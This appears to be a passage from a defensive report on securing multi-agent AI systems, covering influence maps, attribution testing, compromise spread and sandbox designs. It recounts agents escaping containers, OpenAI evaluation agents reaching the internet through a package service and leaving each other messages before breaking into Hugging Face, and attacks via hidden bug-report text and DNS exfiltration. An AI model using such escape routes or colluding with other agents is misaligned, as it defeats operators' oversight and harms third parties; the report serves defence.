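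The method also works on the purchasing department if we make some assumptions about its tree. Suppose Purchasing and Finance are top-level branches. The mailbox and the notes belong to Purchasing and have a sensitivity factor of 1, while the bank account belongs to Finance and has a factor of 1.75. The mail reader's own actions then span 1/8 = 0.125. If the payment agent can read the account balance as well as the notes, the influence potential from the mail reader to the payment agent is 0.875, which is above the threshold, so the mail reader gets an arrow to the payment agent. The mail reader's effective autonomy now includes the bank account, which raises its span to 0.875 and puts it over the same budget.

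This result depends on the formula for shared resources, which counts what the receiving agent can read but ignores what it can write. If the payment agent could send money but read nothing except the notes, the influence potential would be zero and the arrow would disappear, even though the fraud would work just as well. A company using the method should include the receiver's other actions when it computes the potential, or keep every meeting that leads to a sensitive action, regardless of its score.

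Parisel presents the theory as a conservative screen for use at design time. It does not measure what a compromised agent would do. A path of several arrows may involve a different resource at each step, so information may be unable to travel the whole path. The model leaves out timing, and it puts reading a resource and deleting it at the same location, so the distance between them is zero. The company also has to supply the tree, the labels, the threshold and the budget. Parisel leaves the accuracy of the screening to future work, so the rate of false alarms is still unknown.

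Comparing every pair of actions takes little computation. For n agents with m permissions each, it takes at most n(n − 1)m² steps, or 12,000 for six agents with 20 permissions each.

### Links and tools that appear later

A company could instead build its map from logs of what the agents did. This avoids including links that agents never use, but it misses links that were inactive during the period the logs cover. In the purchasing fraud, two weeks passed between the false note and the payment, so a one-day sample of the traffic could have captured the note being written or being read, but not both.

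*Reachability, Not Observation* (Takashita, 2026) compares what a defender sees at one moment with what the defender must block over time. In a small example with four nodes, the aim is to keep nodes 0 and 1 apart from nodes 2 and 3. The live links are 0–1 and 2–3 at even steps, and 0–2 and 1–3 at odd steps. A defender who inspects the network at an even step sees no link crossing the boundary and blocks nothing. Something that starts at node 0 can then move to node 1 and, one step later, to node 3. Keeping the two sides apart requires blocking 0–2 and 1–3, which were not live during the inspection.

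If the links that cross the boundary are live during only one step of a T-step cycle, a defender who watches w steps in a row has a w/T chance of seeing them, so watching for longer helps only in proportion to the time spent. In a simulated network of 16,384 nodes with rotating links, no link crossed the boundary 93% of the time, yet a permanent barrier required blocking 8,192 links.

That network was designed to rotate. When Takashita applied the same comparison to records of the Internet's large-scale structure, two years of rewiring at most doubled the number of links visible in a typical snapshot. Observation can therefore work fairly well for networks that change slowly. Agent systems may change faster, since some agents load tools on demand or start other agents.

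Takashita asked a commercial coding agent to list its own tools during one session. It had 143, of which 43 were visible at the start and 100 appeared only after a search. The agent sorted what its tools could do into ten kinds of effect, such as changing a file or contacting a person. The 43 visible tools already covered all ten, so the hidden tools added no new kinds of effect. One of the visible tools was a shell, which runs arbitrary commands. When Takashita removed every other tool known to produce a given kind of effect, the shell could still produce it in five of the ten cases.

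A map of permissions should record what each agent can do instead of the names of its tools, because an agent without a "send file" tool can still send files if it has a shell and a network connection. The inventory covered only one session, relied on the agent's own reading of the tool descriptions, and left out the approvals that might have blocked individual calls.

The same paper tested an alternative to observation, tracing possible paths through the code, on a trading application. Takashita planted eight forbidden routes in the code, for example from a chat function to the function that places orders. An existing check that searched for dangerous names found two of the routes. A program that traced every possible chain of function calls found all eight. But tracing can also miss paths. On a second application, the program at first reported 3 dangerous entry points when there were 11,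 because it did not recognise two ways in which that application connected its parts.

Li and colleagues face a related trade-off because they score only channels whose messages a task used. This keeps unused links out of the ranking, but a channel that opens once a quarter may never appear in it.

Some systems are impossible to map in full. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish between systems that one organisation governs, systems in which several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, and open networks with no central authority. The purchasing department's system belongs to the first group. If a supplier's agent started to negotiate with the mail reader, the company could list what its own side may read and write, but it would have to rely on the supplier for the rest.

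### Protecting the best-connected agents first

Research on epidemics offers a simple rule for using such a map, called targeted immunisation: protect the nodes with the most links first. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, in *Immunization of complex networks*, derived it from a model in which every node is either healthy or infected. Infection passes along links at one rate and infected nodes recover at another. The ratio of the two is the spreading rate λ, and an infection persists only if λ exceeds a threshold:

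λc = ⟨k⟩ / ⟨k²⟩

Here ⟨k⟩ is the average number of links per node, and ⟨k²⟩ is the average of that number squared. A few hubs raise ⟨k²⟩ far more than ⟨k⟩, which lowers the threshold. In some hub-heavy networks, the threshold approaches zero as the network grows, so even a weak infection can persist.

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani simulated networks of 10,000 to a million nodes, with an average of six links per node and a spreading rate of 0.25. In a network without large hubs, immunising about 38% of nodes at random ended the infection. In a network with hubs, random immunisation failed unless it covered nearly every node, but immunising the best-connected nodes first ended the infection at about 16%. These thresholds are rough. For the 16% case, an approximate formula in the 2014 review *Epidemic processes in complex networks* gives about 7%.

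The rule looks even better in the message-only star, where making the orchestrator immune cuts all the workers off from each other. But the model assumes that contacts happen at random and that every link carries the infection equally well.

Random contact describes a workflow poorly, though it fits the naming game that Passaro and colleagues simulated fairly well. In a workflow, the orchestrator chooses whom to call, and the payment agent looks up a supplier only when there is an invoice to pay. A link that carries one message a month may matter more than one that carries a thousand messages.

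The assumption that content spreads uniformly is no more realistic, since agents in the experiments described earlier often reworded or dropped planted content as they passed it on. *Mind Viruses* (2026) measures spread by exposing fresh agents to an infected one, checking whether they have saved the content along with instructions to spread it, and repeating this down the chain. If each contact has probability p of passing on the infection, it tends to grow when agents interact with more than 1/p others. At the 16% shown in the paper's illustration, that means more than six. No agent in the purchasing department has that many contacts, but the false account number did not need to spread this way to cause harm.

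The rule also requires more dependable immunity than agents have. *Epidemic spreading with immunization rate on complex networks* (2011) calculated that in very large hub-heavy networks, protecting the hubs fails unless all of them become completely immune. No known defence against prompt injection makes an agent completely immune. *Agent-Native Immune System* (2026) applies an epidemic model to agents and adds that resistance can wear off, for instance when new text pushes an earlier warning out of an agent's context. The 2011 result doesn't apply directly to a system of six agents, where partly protecting the orchestrator would still reduce the risk.

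Targeted immunisation also requires a map of the whole network, which *Percolation on complex networks* (2021) considers impractical in many real situations. *Epidemic dynamics on complex networks* discusses an alternative called acquaintance immunisation, which picks nodes at random and protects one neighbour of each. This tends to find hubs because they are neighbours of many nodes. The method could help where several organisations run the agents, whereas a company that owns all of its agents can map the network from their configuration.

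The greatest mismatch is that epidemic models are used to minimise the number of infected nodes, and the purchasing fraud had only one. Protecting hubs first is a sensible default against content that copies itself through a large population of agents, but it is less useful in a small workflow where one agent can make payments and another can edit what the first agent reads.

### Keeping the map confidential

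An attacker can also use a good map to choose which agents to target, and the attacks by Liang and colleagues were far more successful when the attacker knew the wiring.

*Web Weaver* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker who controls one ordinary agent can often reconstruct the links among all the agents in the system. The paper measured success with the F1 score, which is 1 when the attacker finds every link and guesses none wrongly. Across four sets of tasks, the attack scored 0.79–0.82 when it only listened and 0.87–1 when it also manipulated other agents. The tests used small models in systems of up to 20 agents and did not include live systems. The attacker already knew which agents took part and could learn from conversations in similar systems.

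Two defences are designed to hide the wiring. *Concealing LLM-Based Multi-Agent Topology via Phantom Structure Injection* (2026) presents outsiders with an invented topology while the real one does the task. Cheung, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion*, object that this fails if the real messages leak. They instead add decoy links, over which agents send each other plausible but unnecessary messages. The decoys cut the F1 score of the strongest method for inferring the topology from over 0.87 to 0.62. Three decoys used about 1,000 extra tokens, and accuracy on most tasks stayed within the researchers' five-point margin. In star networks answering difficult science questions, accuracy fell by about two points, and the researchers could not rule out a loss larger than the margin.

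At a score of 0.62, an attacker still has much of the real structure. Decoys also add a risk that these tests did not measure. A decoy message is text that one agent writes and another reads, so each decoy link adds a real arrow to the influence graph. If the sender is compromised, the attacker gains another route to the receiver. A decoy link from the mail reader to the payment agent would be especially risky.

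Li and colleagues assume that the attacker already knows the topology, and a company would be wise to assume the same. It should still restrict access to the map, especially the list of permissions, which is harder to infer from conversations than the links are. It should also keep the map out of any file the agents can read.

### Producing a ranked list

These methods can be combined into a short procedure:

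1. List every agent and everything it can read, write, run or approve. Take this from the configuration and the access-control settings, and use logs only to find omissions. Include tools that load later, and record a shell by its effects.
2. Draw an arrow for each message channel, for each resource that one agent writes and another reads, and for each approval. Include shared instructions and memory.
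3. For each agent, find the worst action it can take or cause without help from a second compromised agent. Repeat the search with the orchestrator deleted, to find routes that bypass it.
4. Check the permissions of each agent by itself, including agents with no arrows, against a budget such as Parisel's.
5. Sort the agents by that worst action. Among agents with equally serious actions, put those that read text from outsiders first, because they are easier to compromise. Use degree and betweenness only to settle remaining ties.
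6. Test the agents at the top in the running system, where methods such as ablation and Shapley values can show whether their influence is real.

In the purchasing department, the mail reader, the orchestrator and the payment agent form the top group, since any one of them could send money to an attacker even if the other five agents did their jobs. The mail reader ranks first because it reads messages from strangers. The checker comes after this group because, although it could approve a fraudulent payment, an honest payment agent would have to propose one. The ledger agent and the drafter follow, and their order depends on how much harm a false invoice status or purchase order could do.

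Before the company adds an agent or a tool, changes a permission, or connects a new file or memory, it should repeat steps 1–5 and compare the new list with the old one. For example, the company might let the drafter correct supplier addresses in the shared notes. If that permission covers the whole file, the drafter can also change bank details and moves into the top group, even though no message channel has changed and its betweenness is still zero.

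## Which agents matter when the running system is tested?

A map of connections and permissions shows which agents could influence an outcome. To find out which ones do, a tester can change one agent, rerun the same tasks and compare the results. The tester might remove the agent, replace its model or instructions, or corrupt it so that it works against its operator. The ranking of a team's agents by influence can vary greatly with the type of change.

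### Leave-one-out scores and Shapley values

Let v(S) be the system's average score when only the agents in group S are working. The score can be anything the tester can measure, such as the share of tasks completed or of fraudulent payments stopped. In a team N, an agent's leave-one-out score is the loss when that agent alone is missing:

leave-one-out(i) = v(N) − v(N without i)

This is cheap to measure, but it misleads when agents can cover for each other. Suppose the purchasing department adds a second checker, and either checker can stop a bad payment. The tester submits bad payments and scores 1 for each one stopped:

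| Checkers working | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| First only | 1 |
| Second only | 1 |
| Both | 1 |

Removing either checker leaves the score at 1, so each has a leave-one-out score of 1 − 1 = 0, even though removing both lets every bad payment through.

The Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, averages an agent's marginal effect over all groups of the other agents. With n agents, and summing over every group S that excludes agent i:

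Shapley(i) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The weights can be understood by adding the agents one at a time, in random order, and crediting each with the resulting change in the score. The first checker added raises the score from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each checker comes first in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2.

Both results are correct. The zero means that the company can lose one checker without harm, which is a good reason to have two, but it would be a mistake to conclude that it can remove both. Using the Shapley value avoids this mistake, but calculating it exactly requires testing every group of agents. For six agents, that means 63 groups, compared with seven for leave-one-out.

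### Four ways to change an agent

Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents That Matter*, compared these methods on teams of four or five specialised workers running on GPT-5.4. They used four benchmarks:

- PlanCraft, where agents craft items in a text version of Minecraft
- WorkBench, which has office tasks involving calendars, email and customer records
- BrowseComp-Plus, which asks research questions about a fixed collection of 100,000 documents
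- LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems

Each team also had one of four topologies. In independent teams, the workers never communicated, and in decentralised teams, each worker shared its findings with all the others. A centralised team was a star with an added orchestrator, and a hybrid team was a star whose workers could also talk to each other.

The researchers used four methods: they removed an agent and reran the tasks, asked a language model to estimate the effect of removing an agent without a rerun, replaced an agent's model with the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, or gave an agent instructions improved by an automatic optimiser.

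Removing an agent lowered success in 91% of the combinations tested. The orchestrator mattered most in every centralised and hybrid team, with a Shapley value of 16–34 percentage points of task success. Replacing the orchestrator's model changed success by only −4 to +3 points, so having an agent in that position mattered much more than which of the two models filled it.

Lu and colleagues measured how evenly importance was spread with a normalised entropy score. It is 0 if one agent has all the importance and 1 if every agent has the same amount. These are the scores for centralised teams, based on Shapley values:

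| Benchmark | Removing an agent | Replacing its model |
|---|---|---|
| PlanCraft | 0.58 | 0.93 |
| WorkBench | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.48 | 0.75 |

Removal concentrated importance in a few agents, while replacement spread it out. The hybrid teams showed the same pattern on all four benchmarks, but decentralised PlanCraft teams showed the reverse. With leave-one-out scores, the pattern held in only two of the four centralised teams.

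Leave-one-out used 2.2–11.9 times fewer tokens than the methods that test many combinations of agents. On BrowseComp-Plus, one round of removals cost about $1,860 instead of $4,160. For removal, the leave-one-out rankings had an average correlation of 0.82 with the Shapley rankings, where 1 is perfect agreement. Some of this agreement came from agents that both methods easily find because the team could not work without them, such as the only agent in the LiveCodeBench teams that could edit the program. Agreement was much lower on WorkBench, where two workers had the same job, as in the two-checker problem, and it fell to 0.10 in the decentralised team.

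Asking a model to imagine an agent's absence took far less computation than removing the agent, but it was unreliable. On PlanCraft, the model's predictions differed from the results of real removals in 30–52% of cases, mostly because it predicted success where the real team failed. GPT-5.4 predicted no better than the smaller GPT-5-mini. A security team that relied on these predictions would overestimate how well the system works with agents missing. Across the four benchmarks, importance scores calculated from the predictions were typically almost twice as large as those from real removals, and the exaggeration was greatest for orchestrators.

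The results of actually removing agents are also noisy. When the researchers repeated the removals on PlanCraft, the two sets of results correlated at 0.76–0.86, so small differences between agents may be due to chance.

An agent's importance also depends on what the tester scores. Lu and colleagues replaced one agent's model at a time in MDTeamGPT, a team of medical agents. The agents' ranking for diagnostic accuracy was almost the reverse of their ranking for medical ethics. Replacing the specialist's model slightly reduced accuracy but raised the ethics score by six points, the largest improvement for any agent.

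### Replaying a single failure

These methods average over many tasks, but after an incident a company usually wants to know which step caused one particular failure. Asking a language model to find that step by reading the log works badly. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) cites a benchmark on which the best method of this kind identified the right step only about 14% of the time.

Shah's tool instead restores the exact state before a chosen step, has the same model make that decision again, and lets the run continue from there. It repeats this many times and measures how often the bad outcome returns. If the outcome becomes much rarer, the decision mattered.

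However, redrawing an early step also redraws everything after it. In an invented three-step run, the orchestrator first chooses which email to open, which makes no difference. The mail reader then chooses to record a suspicious account number half the time. Finally, the payment agent pays whatever account is on file.

| Step redrawn | Bad payments |
|---|---|
| Orchestrator's choice of email | 50% |
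| Mail reader's decision | 50% |
| Payment | 100% |

The orchestrator appears as responsible as the mail reader only because resampling its choice also makes the mail reader decide again. Shah's rule is to blame the latest step that still has a statistically clear effect, which here is the mail reader's decision. Resampling the agents' decisions after that step does not save the run.

The rule picks out one step, so it can't describe a failure that needs two mistakes. For those cases, Shah computes Shapley values for steps instead of agents. In a synthetic test where the outcome was bad only if two steps both went wrong, those steps received values of 0.44 and 0.45, and an irrelevant third step received about zero.

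Shah validated both methods only on small artificial models with known causes. The tool also does not handle real tools with side effects such as bank transfers, which a replay cannot reverse. In the purchasing department, a replay would need a simulated bank and a copy of the supplier notes from before the false entry, which was made two weeks before the payment.

### Useful agents and dangerous agents

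Most of these studies measure how much an agent contributes to the task, whereas a defender needs to know how much harm the agent could do if it turned hostile. The two can differ greatly, as the purchasing department's checker shows. On a set of honest invoices, removing the checker would save tokens without reducing task success, because its only job is to reject bad payments. A ranking by task success would therefore place it last and might even lead developers to delete it.

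Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, tested the same agents both by removing one agent and by injecting false content into one agent's work. They ran teams of five on 50 cases per workflow. The table shows agents' shares of the total loss of quality in two of their four workflows. Each column adds up to about 100% within a workflow, and the table omits agents that accounted for about 1% or less of the loss in both tests.

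| Workflow | Agent's job | Share of loss when removed | Share of loss when strongly corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical reasoning | Find the values | 89% | 53% |
| Numerical reasoning | Supply the calculation rules | 8% | 14% |
| Numerical reasoning | Do the calculation | 1% | 31% |
| Numerical reasoning | Write the final answer | 2% | 2% |
| Medical safety | Collect the case facts | 15% | 33% |
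| Medical safety | Assess the risk | 5% | 35% |
| Medical safety | Recommend the next step | 78% | 32% |

Removing the agent that did the calculation had almost no effect, but it was the second most damaging agent when its output was wrong. A likely reason is that a later agent can redo a missing calculation but has less reason to redo one it has already received. The risk assessor also mattered little when it was missing, but it was the most damaging agent in its workflow when it was wrong.

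Jiang and colleagues also scored how much of each agent's content ended up in the final answer. In their four main workflows, this score had an average correlation of 0.87 with the damage from strong corruption. But the last agent in those workflows had to pass the answer on unchanged. In another workflow, the last agent merged and formatted the work of several specialists. It scored very low, yet corrupting this agent sharply reduced the quality of the output, because it could rewrite everything the others had produced. The score is therefore a better guide to an agent's danger when the system stops that agent from changing other agents' work.

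A lower quality score is still an imperfect measure of harm, because an attacker who wants the company's money may prefer the department to work normally. Task success can also rise after a compromise. In *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026), hijacking the last of three robot agents increased success from 2 in 5 runs to 4 in 5, which the paper attributes to the other two working harder. A tester who looked only at task success would have concluded that the hijacking helped, although five runs are too few to rule out chance.

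In *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026) used Shapley values to measure how much agents' actions contributed to harm. They simulated economies, financial markets and social networks until something extreme happened, such as a surge in volatility. They then replaced different combinations of actions with ones that experts considered safe, reran the simulation and measured how the risk changed. A small subset of agents typically drove each event. Measuring contributions to harm is closer to what a defender needs, but none of the agents was hostile, and the method only explains events that have already happened.

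### Planting the same compromise in each agent

A more direct test plants a compromise in each agent in turn and measures the harm. It could work like this:

1. Choose a harm that a program can check, such as money reaching an account that the company has not approved.
2. Copy the system into an environment with a simulated bank and mail server, and restore the same starting state before every run.
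3. Give one agent a hostile goal by changing its instructions. Leave its permissions and every other agent as they are, as Kavathekar and colleagues do in their benchmark.
4. Run the same tasks with and without the compromise, then move the same goal to the next agent.
5. Record the harm, which other agents began to act for the attacker, and when anyone noticed.
6. Rank the agents by average harm.

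A model may refuse its hostile instructions, which would make its agent look safe. The tester can avoid this by scripting the agent's outputs. By the usual statistical standards, the test also needs about 200 runs per agent to tell a harm rate of 10% from one of 20%.

A test that compares agents must compromise each one in the same way. *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (2026) attacked a team of trading agents with a different method for each role, poisoning data for some and altering the agent's input for others. The paper warns that its success rates do not rank the roles, because the attackers had different kinds of access. Such rates combine how easily an attacker can take over an agent with how much the agent can do afterwards. Testers who plant the same compromise in every agent measure only the second, and a defender can then estimate the first separately. The purchasing department's mail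 reader would probably score high on both.

Rahman, Mahfuz and colleagues (2026) give the fullest example of such a test in *HARP*. Their financial system had seven specialists, a router that chose which of them to call, and a fixed program that approved or rejected transactions. They compromised one specialist at a time and compared each run with a clean run of the same request from the same database state. All the agents used GPT-4o mini, and each attack had 50 requests that could trigger it.

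Each agent's score measures how far its behaviour differed from the clean run. "Harm amplification" is the sum of all agents' scores divided by the sum of the compromised agents' scores. The impact score, from 0 to 1, measures how badly the whole run went.

| Compromised agent | Attack | Attack success | Impact, clean run | Impact, compromised run | Harm amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessor | Lower the risk rating | 88% | 0.08 | 0.31 | 4.62 |
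| Customer service | Redirect a transfer | 42% | 0.11 | 0.17 | 3.66 |
| Financial analyst | Alter a stock price | 44% | 0.00 | 0.05 | 3.44 |

The risk assessor ranked first on every measure, which makes sense because later agents treated its rating as evidence. But each agent had a different hostile task, so differences between the tasks may explain some of the gap. The system was also synthetic and used an old model.

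The amplification ratio can fall even when total deviation does not. Under one defence, the financial analyst's ratio fell from 3.44 to 1.52 because the analyst's own deviation more than doubled, while total deviation stayed at 0.55. The defence did reduce attack success from 44% to 6%, but the fall in the ratio did not reflect that improvement. Some of the deviation may also be ordinary variation in wording, which a tester could estimate by comparing two clean runs. Attack success and impact are safer measures for ranking agents.

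The experiment with six-agent networks described earlier moved the same attack between positions but did not vary the agents' permissions. A convincing security ranking would require repeating that design with agents that have different permissions, as in Rahman and colleagues' system.

### Counting the agents that follow

Testers can also plant a compromise to see whether misbehaviour spreads. *Towards Unifying Quantitative Security Benchmarking for Multi Agent Systems* (Sharma, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) proposed an amplification factor, the average number of new agents that each compromised agent infects. Unlike the similarly named ratio in *HARP*, which compares amounts of deviation, this factor counts agents. If a compromised agent's messages reach five others and each has a 30% chance of following the attacker, the factor is 5 × 0.3 = 1.5. A value above 1 means the compromise can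 spread at a growing rate, at least until it runs out of new agents.

Sharma and colleagues described four scenarios for measuring the factor but reported no measurements. A tester would also have to decide which agents count as infected. In the purchasing fraud, the payment agent and the checker used a false account number but never adopted the attacker's goal. If only agents that adopt the goal count, the factor is zero even though the money was lost. If any agent that acts on false information counts, the factor is at least two. It is therefore useful alongside a measure of harm, but would be a poor replacement for it.

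*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested how readily an agent continues another agent's misbehaviour. The researchers gave four models a record of work in progress that ended just before a harmful action, and told them to continue. The models carried out the harmful action in 40–95% of the 20 scenarios, compared with 0–5% during normal tasks. These rates were also 5–45 percentage points higher than when the researchers asked for the same action directly.

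These are high rates, but the models received the record as their own earlier work, which is probably more persuasive than a message from another agent. Each model also attempted each scenario only once. Wu and colleagues did not test whether the agents would pass the behaviour on, and they caution that a rate of spread cannot be inferred from one hand-off. That rate also depends on how many other agents a compromised agent contacts before someone stops it.

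*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises an experiment on longer chains. In 2,250 trials on an isolated copy of OpenClaw, a single message could make an agent save hostile instructions in its startup file and send them to other agents. Instructions sent through web links or add-on skills averaged more than four hand-offs in tests that stopped at five, while instructions sent only as text averaged three. These averages measure the length of a chain, not the number of agents infected at each step.

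The experiment also shows why testers should record both spread and harm. Filters on what the agents could execute sometimes blocked the harmful command but left the instructions in place, and the agents kept passing them on. A test that counted only immediate damage would have rated those agents safe, although the instructions could still do harm if they reached an agent with broader permissions.

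## What can a sandbox contain, and what passes through it?

The rankings so far assume that an agent can reach only what its configuration lists, which is true only if something enforces the configuration. A hijacked agent with a shell and an open network connection could read another agent's files, take its keys or contact the attacker's server. Each of these would add an arrow that the company's influence graph doesn't show. A sandbox removes those unplanned arrows but leaves the planned ones, including the ones for every message that an orchestrator sends to its workers.

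### From system-call filters to protected hardware

Every program relies on the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open files, use the network and start other programs, and it requests each of these with a system call. The kinds of isolation below, listed from weakest to strongest, differ in how much separates a hostile agent from the kernel of the host, the computer the agent runs on. Designers often layer several.

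| Isolation | How it works | What an escaping agent would attack |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on system calls and file paths | The host's kernel refuses calls and paths outside a list; Linux has seccomp for calls and Landlock for paths | The host's kernel, through any call still on the list |
| Container | The agent gets its own view of files, processes and network but shares the host's kernel | The host's kernel, or a mistake in the container's settings |
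| Separate kernel | The agent's calls go to a kernel of its own, usually inside a virtual machine | The software between that kernel and the host, usually a hypervisor |
| Confidential virtual machine | The processor also hides the virtual machine's memory from the host and the hypervisor | The processor's firmware, or indirect signals such as timing |

The software layers do not reliably contain the strongest current agents. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) cites cases in which agents escaped from containers and virtual machines by exploiting bugs and misconfigurations. It also cites an October 2026 OpenAI report that describes several escapes during training.

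A confidential virtual machine protects the program inside it from the host, but doesn't by itself restrain that program. A cloud customer might use one to keep data from the company that owns the computer. It becomes useful for controlling agents when the defender runs the supervising software in its own confidential virtual machine, because an agent that takes over the host still can't reach that software.

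### Controlling the network and the keys

A sealed agent would be useless. The payment agent has to reach the bank, and most agents have to reach the company that runs their model. An outbound allowlist specifies the destinations an agent may contact, and software outside the sandbox blocks traffic to all others. The allowlist has to cover every type of traffic, including address lookups. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that sent a developer's secrets out through these lookups, which one permitted command could trigger without approval.

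The agent uses a fake key in its requests, and a credential broker substitutes the real one only when a request goes to an approved destination. A hijacked agent can therefore reveal only the fake key. The destination may still leak the real key, for example by repeating the request in its reply. Abdollahi and colleagues suggest tying credentials to their holder to reduce that risk.

The broker hides the key but still lets the agent use the account. It attaches the real key to any request the policy allows, no matter who controls the agent. This is the confused deputy problem again, with the broker as the deputy.

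### OpenShell and Airlock

OpenShell, a runtime from the chip maker Nvidia, combines most of these controls. Abdollahi and colleagues describe its parts, which would work together like this for the payment agent:

1. The company creates the agent through the gateway, the only part that people use directly. It supplies a list of permitted destinations, a list of permitted file paths and the bank key.
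2. A compute driver places the agent's sandbox and its supervisor in separate environments, such as two containers. It also sets up an outer fence that closes every network path from the sandbox except the one to the supervisor.
3. Inside the sandbox, a small process without special privileges starts the agent, limits the paths it can touch and intercepts its attempts to open connections. OpenShell calls this process the broker, but it doesn't handle the keys.
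4. The supervisor checks each connection against the policy, adds the real bank key, opens the connection itself and relays the data.

Every agent has its own supervisor, so the payment agent's supervisor can allow access to the bank while the mail reader's refuses it. The weak point is the isolation between an agent and its supervisor. In a conventional installation, software on the host maintains that isolation, so an agent that took over the host could change its own policy and logs.

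Airlock, which researchers at Imperial College London and Microsoft presented in November 2026, uses hardware to enforce the sandbox boundary. One confidential virtual machine holds the agent and the broker, and a second holds the gateway, the supervisor and the compute driver. The agent's machine has only two outside connections, one for network traffic and one for files. The supervisor's machine operates both and also runs a second check on file paths, which applies to everything in the agent's machine, including the broker.

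The threat model assumes that the attacker has already escaped the inner sandbox and controls the kernel of the agent's machine, and that the host may be helping the attacker. Even then, the file and network rules should hold and the keys should stay unreadable. The design assumes that the processor, its firmware, the supervisor's machine and the user who chose the policy can be trusted.

If the attacker takes over the supervisor's machine as well, the rules and the keys are lost, but most of the earlier log survives. Airlock copies its records to an outside ledger that adds entries but never changes or deletes them. A new encrypted web connection opens only after the ledger has recorded it. Records of file accesses reach the ledger within a few seconds, so an attacker could erase only the latest ones.

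Abdollahi and colleagues exclude physical attacks, denial of service and the misuse of remote services that the agent has permission to use. They also accept that some hidden signalling between the agent and the host remains possible. The exclusion of permitted services matters most for a payment agent, because the obvious way to steal money through it is to make an ordinary bank payment.

The evidence that Airlock's protection works is an argument from its design, and the researchers report no attempt to break it. No commercial processor with the necessary Arm hardware was available, so they checked that the system worked in an emulator and measured its speed on a small development board that imitates the protected mode in software.

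The speed test used OpenClaw agents running on GPT-6.1 Sol, with 12 tasks and six runs of each. The average task took 85.7 seconds with ordinary OpenShell in one virtual machine, 91.4 seconds with Airlock, and 95.0 seconds with both Airlock and the ledger. Local work such as running commands took a third longer, but the agents spent most of their time waiting for the model. Bulk transfers between an agent and its supervisor lost 51–70% of their speed, which would noticeably slow an agent that moves large files. The number of steps varied between runs, so the overall slowdown is approximate. About nine extra seconds per task is a small delay to accept for an agent that can move money.

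### Penetration tests of two commercial systems

Strong isolation helps little if the operator doesn't switch it on. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks by IBM researchers on two proprietary agent products in 2025. The researchers had expected that stricter development and review might make such products safer than open-source ones, but they found much the same weaknesses.

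The first product reads bug reports on GitHub and proposes repairs. Some of its agents locate the fault, others edit the code, and a judge picks the best repair. The researchers had access to the product's code and attacked a copy isolated from real customers. An attacker who could only post bug reports could corrupt the proposed repairs and run arbitrary commands on the platform that hosted the product.

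The developers had relied on human approval, reasoning that a user who tagged a report for the assistant consented to anything it then did. But the assistant could read text in a report that the web page did not display, so the user could not know what they were approving. A list of permitted commands also failed, because some of those commands could start other commands. The company's existing monitoring raised no alarm because the activity came from one of its own trusted services.

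The container around the assistant did little to limit the damage because it allowed connections to outside servers and access to storage that held copies of other customers' code.

The second product lets customers build and publish their own agents. It ran any Python code they supplied, with few restrictions, on the assumption that customers would add safeguards before using an agent for real work. When the researchers asked for code that would open a connection to an outside server, the model output a warning that the code might be unsafe and ran it anyway. A debugging page could also run code without involving the model. The container did not limit outbound connections, and it held certificates and internal addresses. Its files persisted between sessions, so one user might have found another user's files.

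Eykholt and colleagues recommend four controls for every deployment:

- **Sandboxing:** unprivileged accounts, isolated containers with system-call limits, outbound access to named destinations only, and a minimal software image with no secrets in it.
- **Fine-grained access control:** permissions that depend on the current task, the user and the sensitivity of the data as well as the agent's role.
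- **Input and output checks:** a search for hidden instructions on the way in, and for credentials or private files on the way out.
- **Logging and monitoring:** records of the agent's reasoning and actions, not just its traffic.

The sandboxing measures would have helped a great deal against the takeover of the hosting platform but much less against the corrupted repairs. The assistant only had to write a bad repair and post it where its repairs normally go, and no sandbox around it would block that.

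Tests of two products can't show how common such weaknesses are, and both are now more than a year old. But a review of OpenClaw's code from February 2026 found related problems. OpenClaw can run tools in containers, but by default its main session runs outside any sandbox with the user's privileges, so a hijacked agent could switch off its own protections. Its permissions also apply at several levels, with complicated rules about which level takes precedence. Eykholt and colleagues warn that users may misconfigure these permissions without noticing.

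### Boundaries that failed at OpenAI and Anthropic

Leading AI companies had containment failures in 2026. Before the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI assumed that agents in its cybersecurity evaluations could not reach the internet. Each run had its own container, and agents got software packages from an internal service instead of public websites. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, that service had previously unknown vulnerabilities.

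One agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox. The outbound network controls still blocked its internet access at first, but it later reached the internet through the package service. Agents in supposedly separate runs also used the service to leave each other messages. OpenAI's monitoring had flagged suspicious activity on June 27, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue. The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13, and OpenAI found evidence of their involvement on July 20.

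*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes the failure partly to incomplete mediation, meaning that some requests never went through a security check. The rules restricted the agents' direct connections but not the connections that the package service could make for them. Many agents could write to the service and read from it, as with the purchasing department's supplier notes. The security of a sandbox is therefore limited by the security of the services that the agent inside it can use.

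OpenAI now requires high-risk model code to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines, with one set of network controls at the sandbox and an independent set around the whole cluster. High-risk workloads may not reach the internet directly or through another service, although some can use a cache of web content. The company is also isolating or replacing the shared services, and developing tools that use its models to test the boundaries regularly. The old design also had several layers, so the security of the new one depends largely on whether its layers fail independently.

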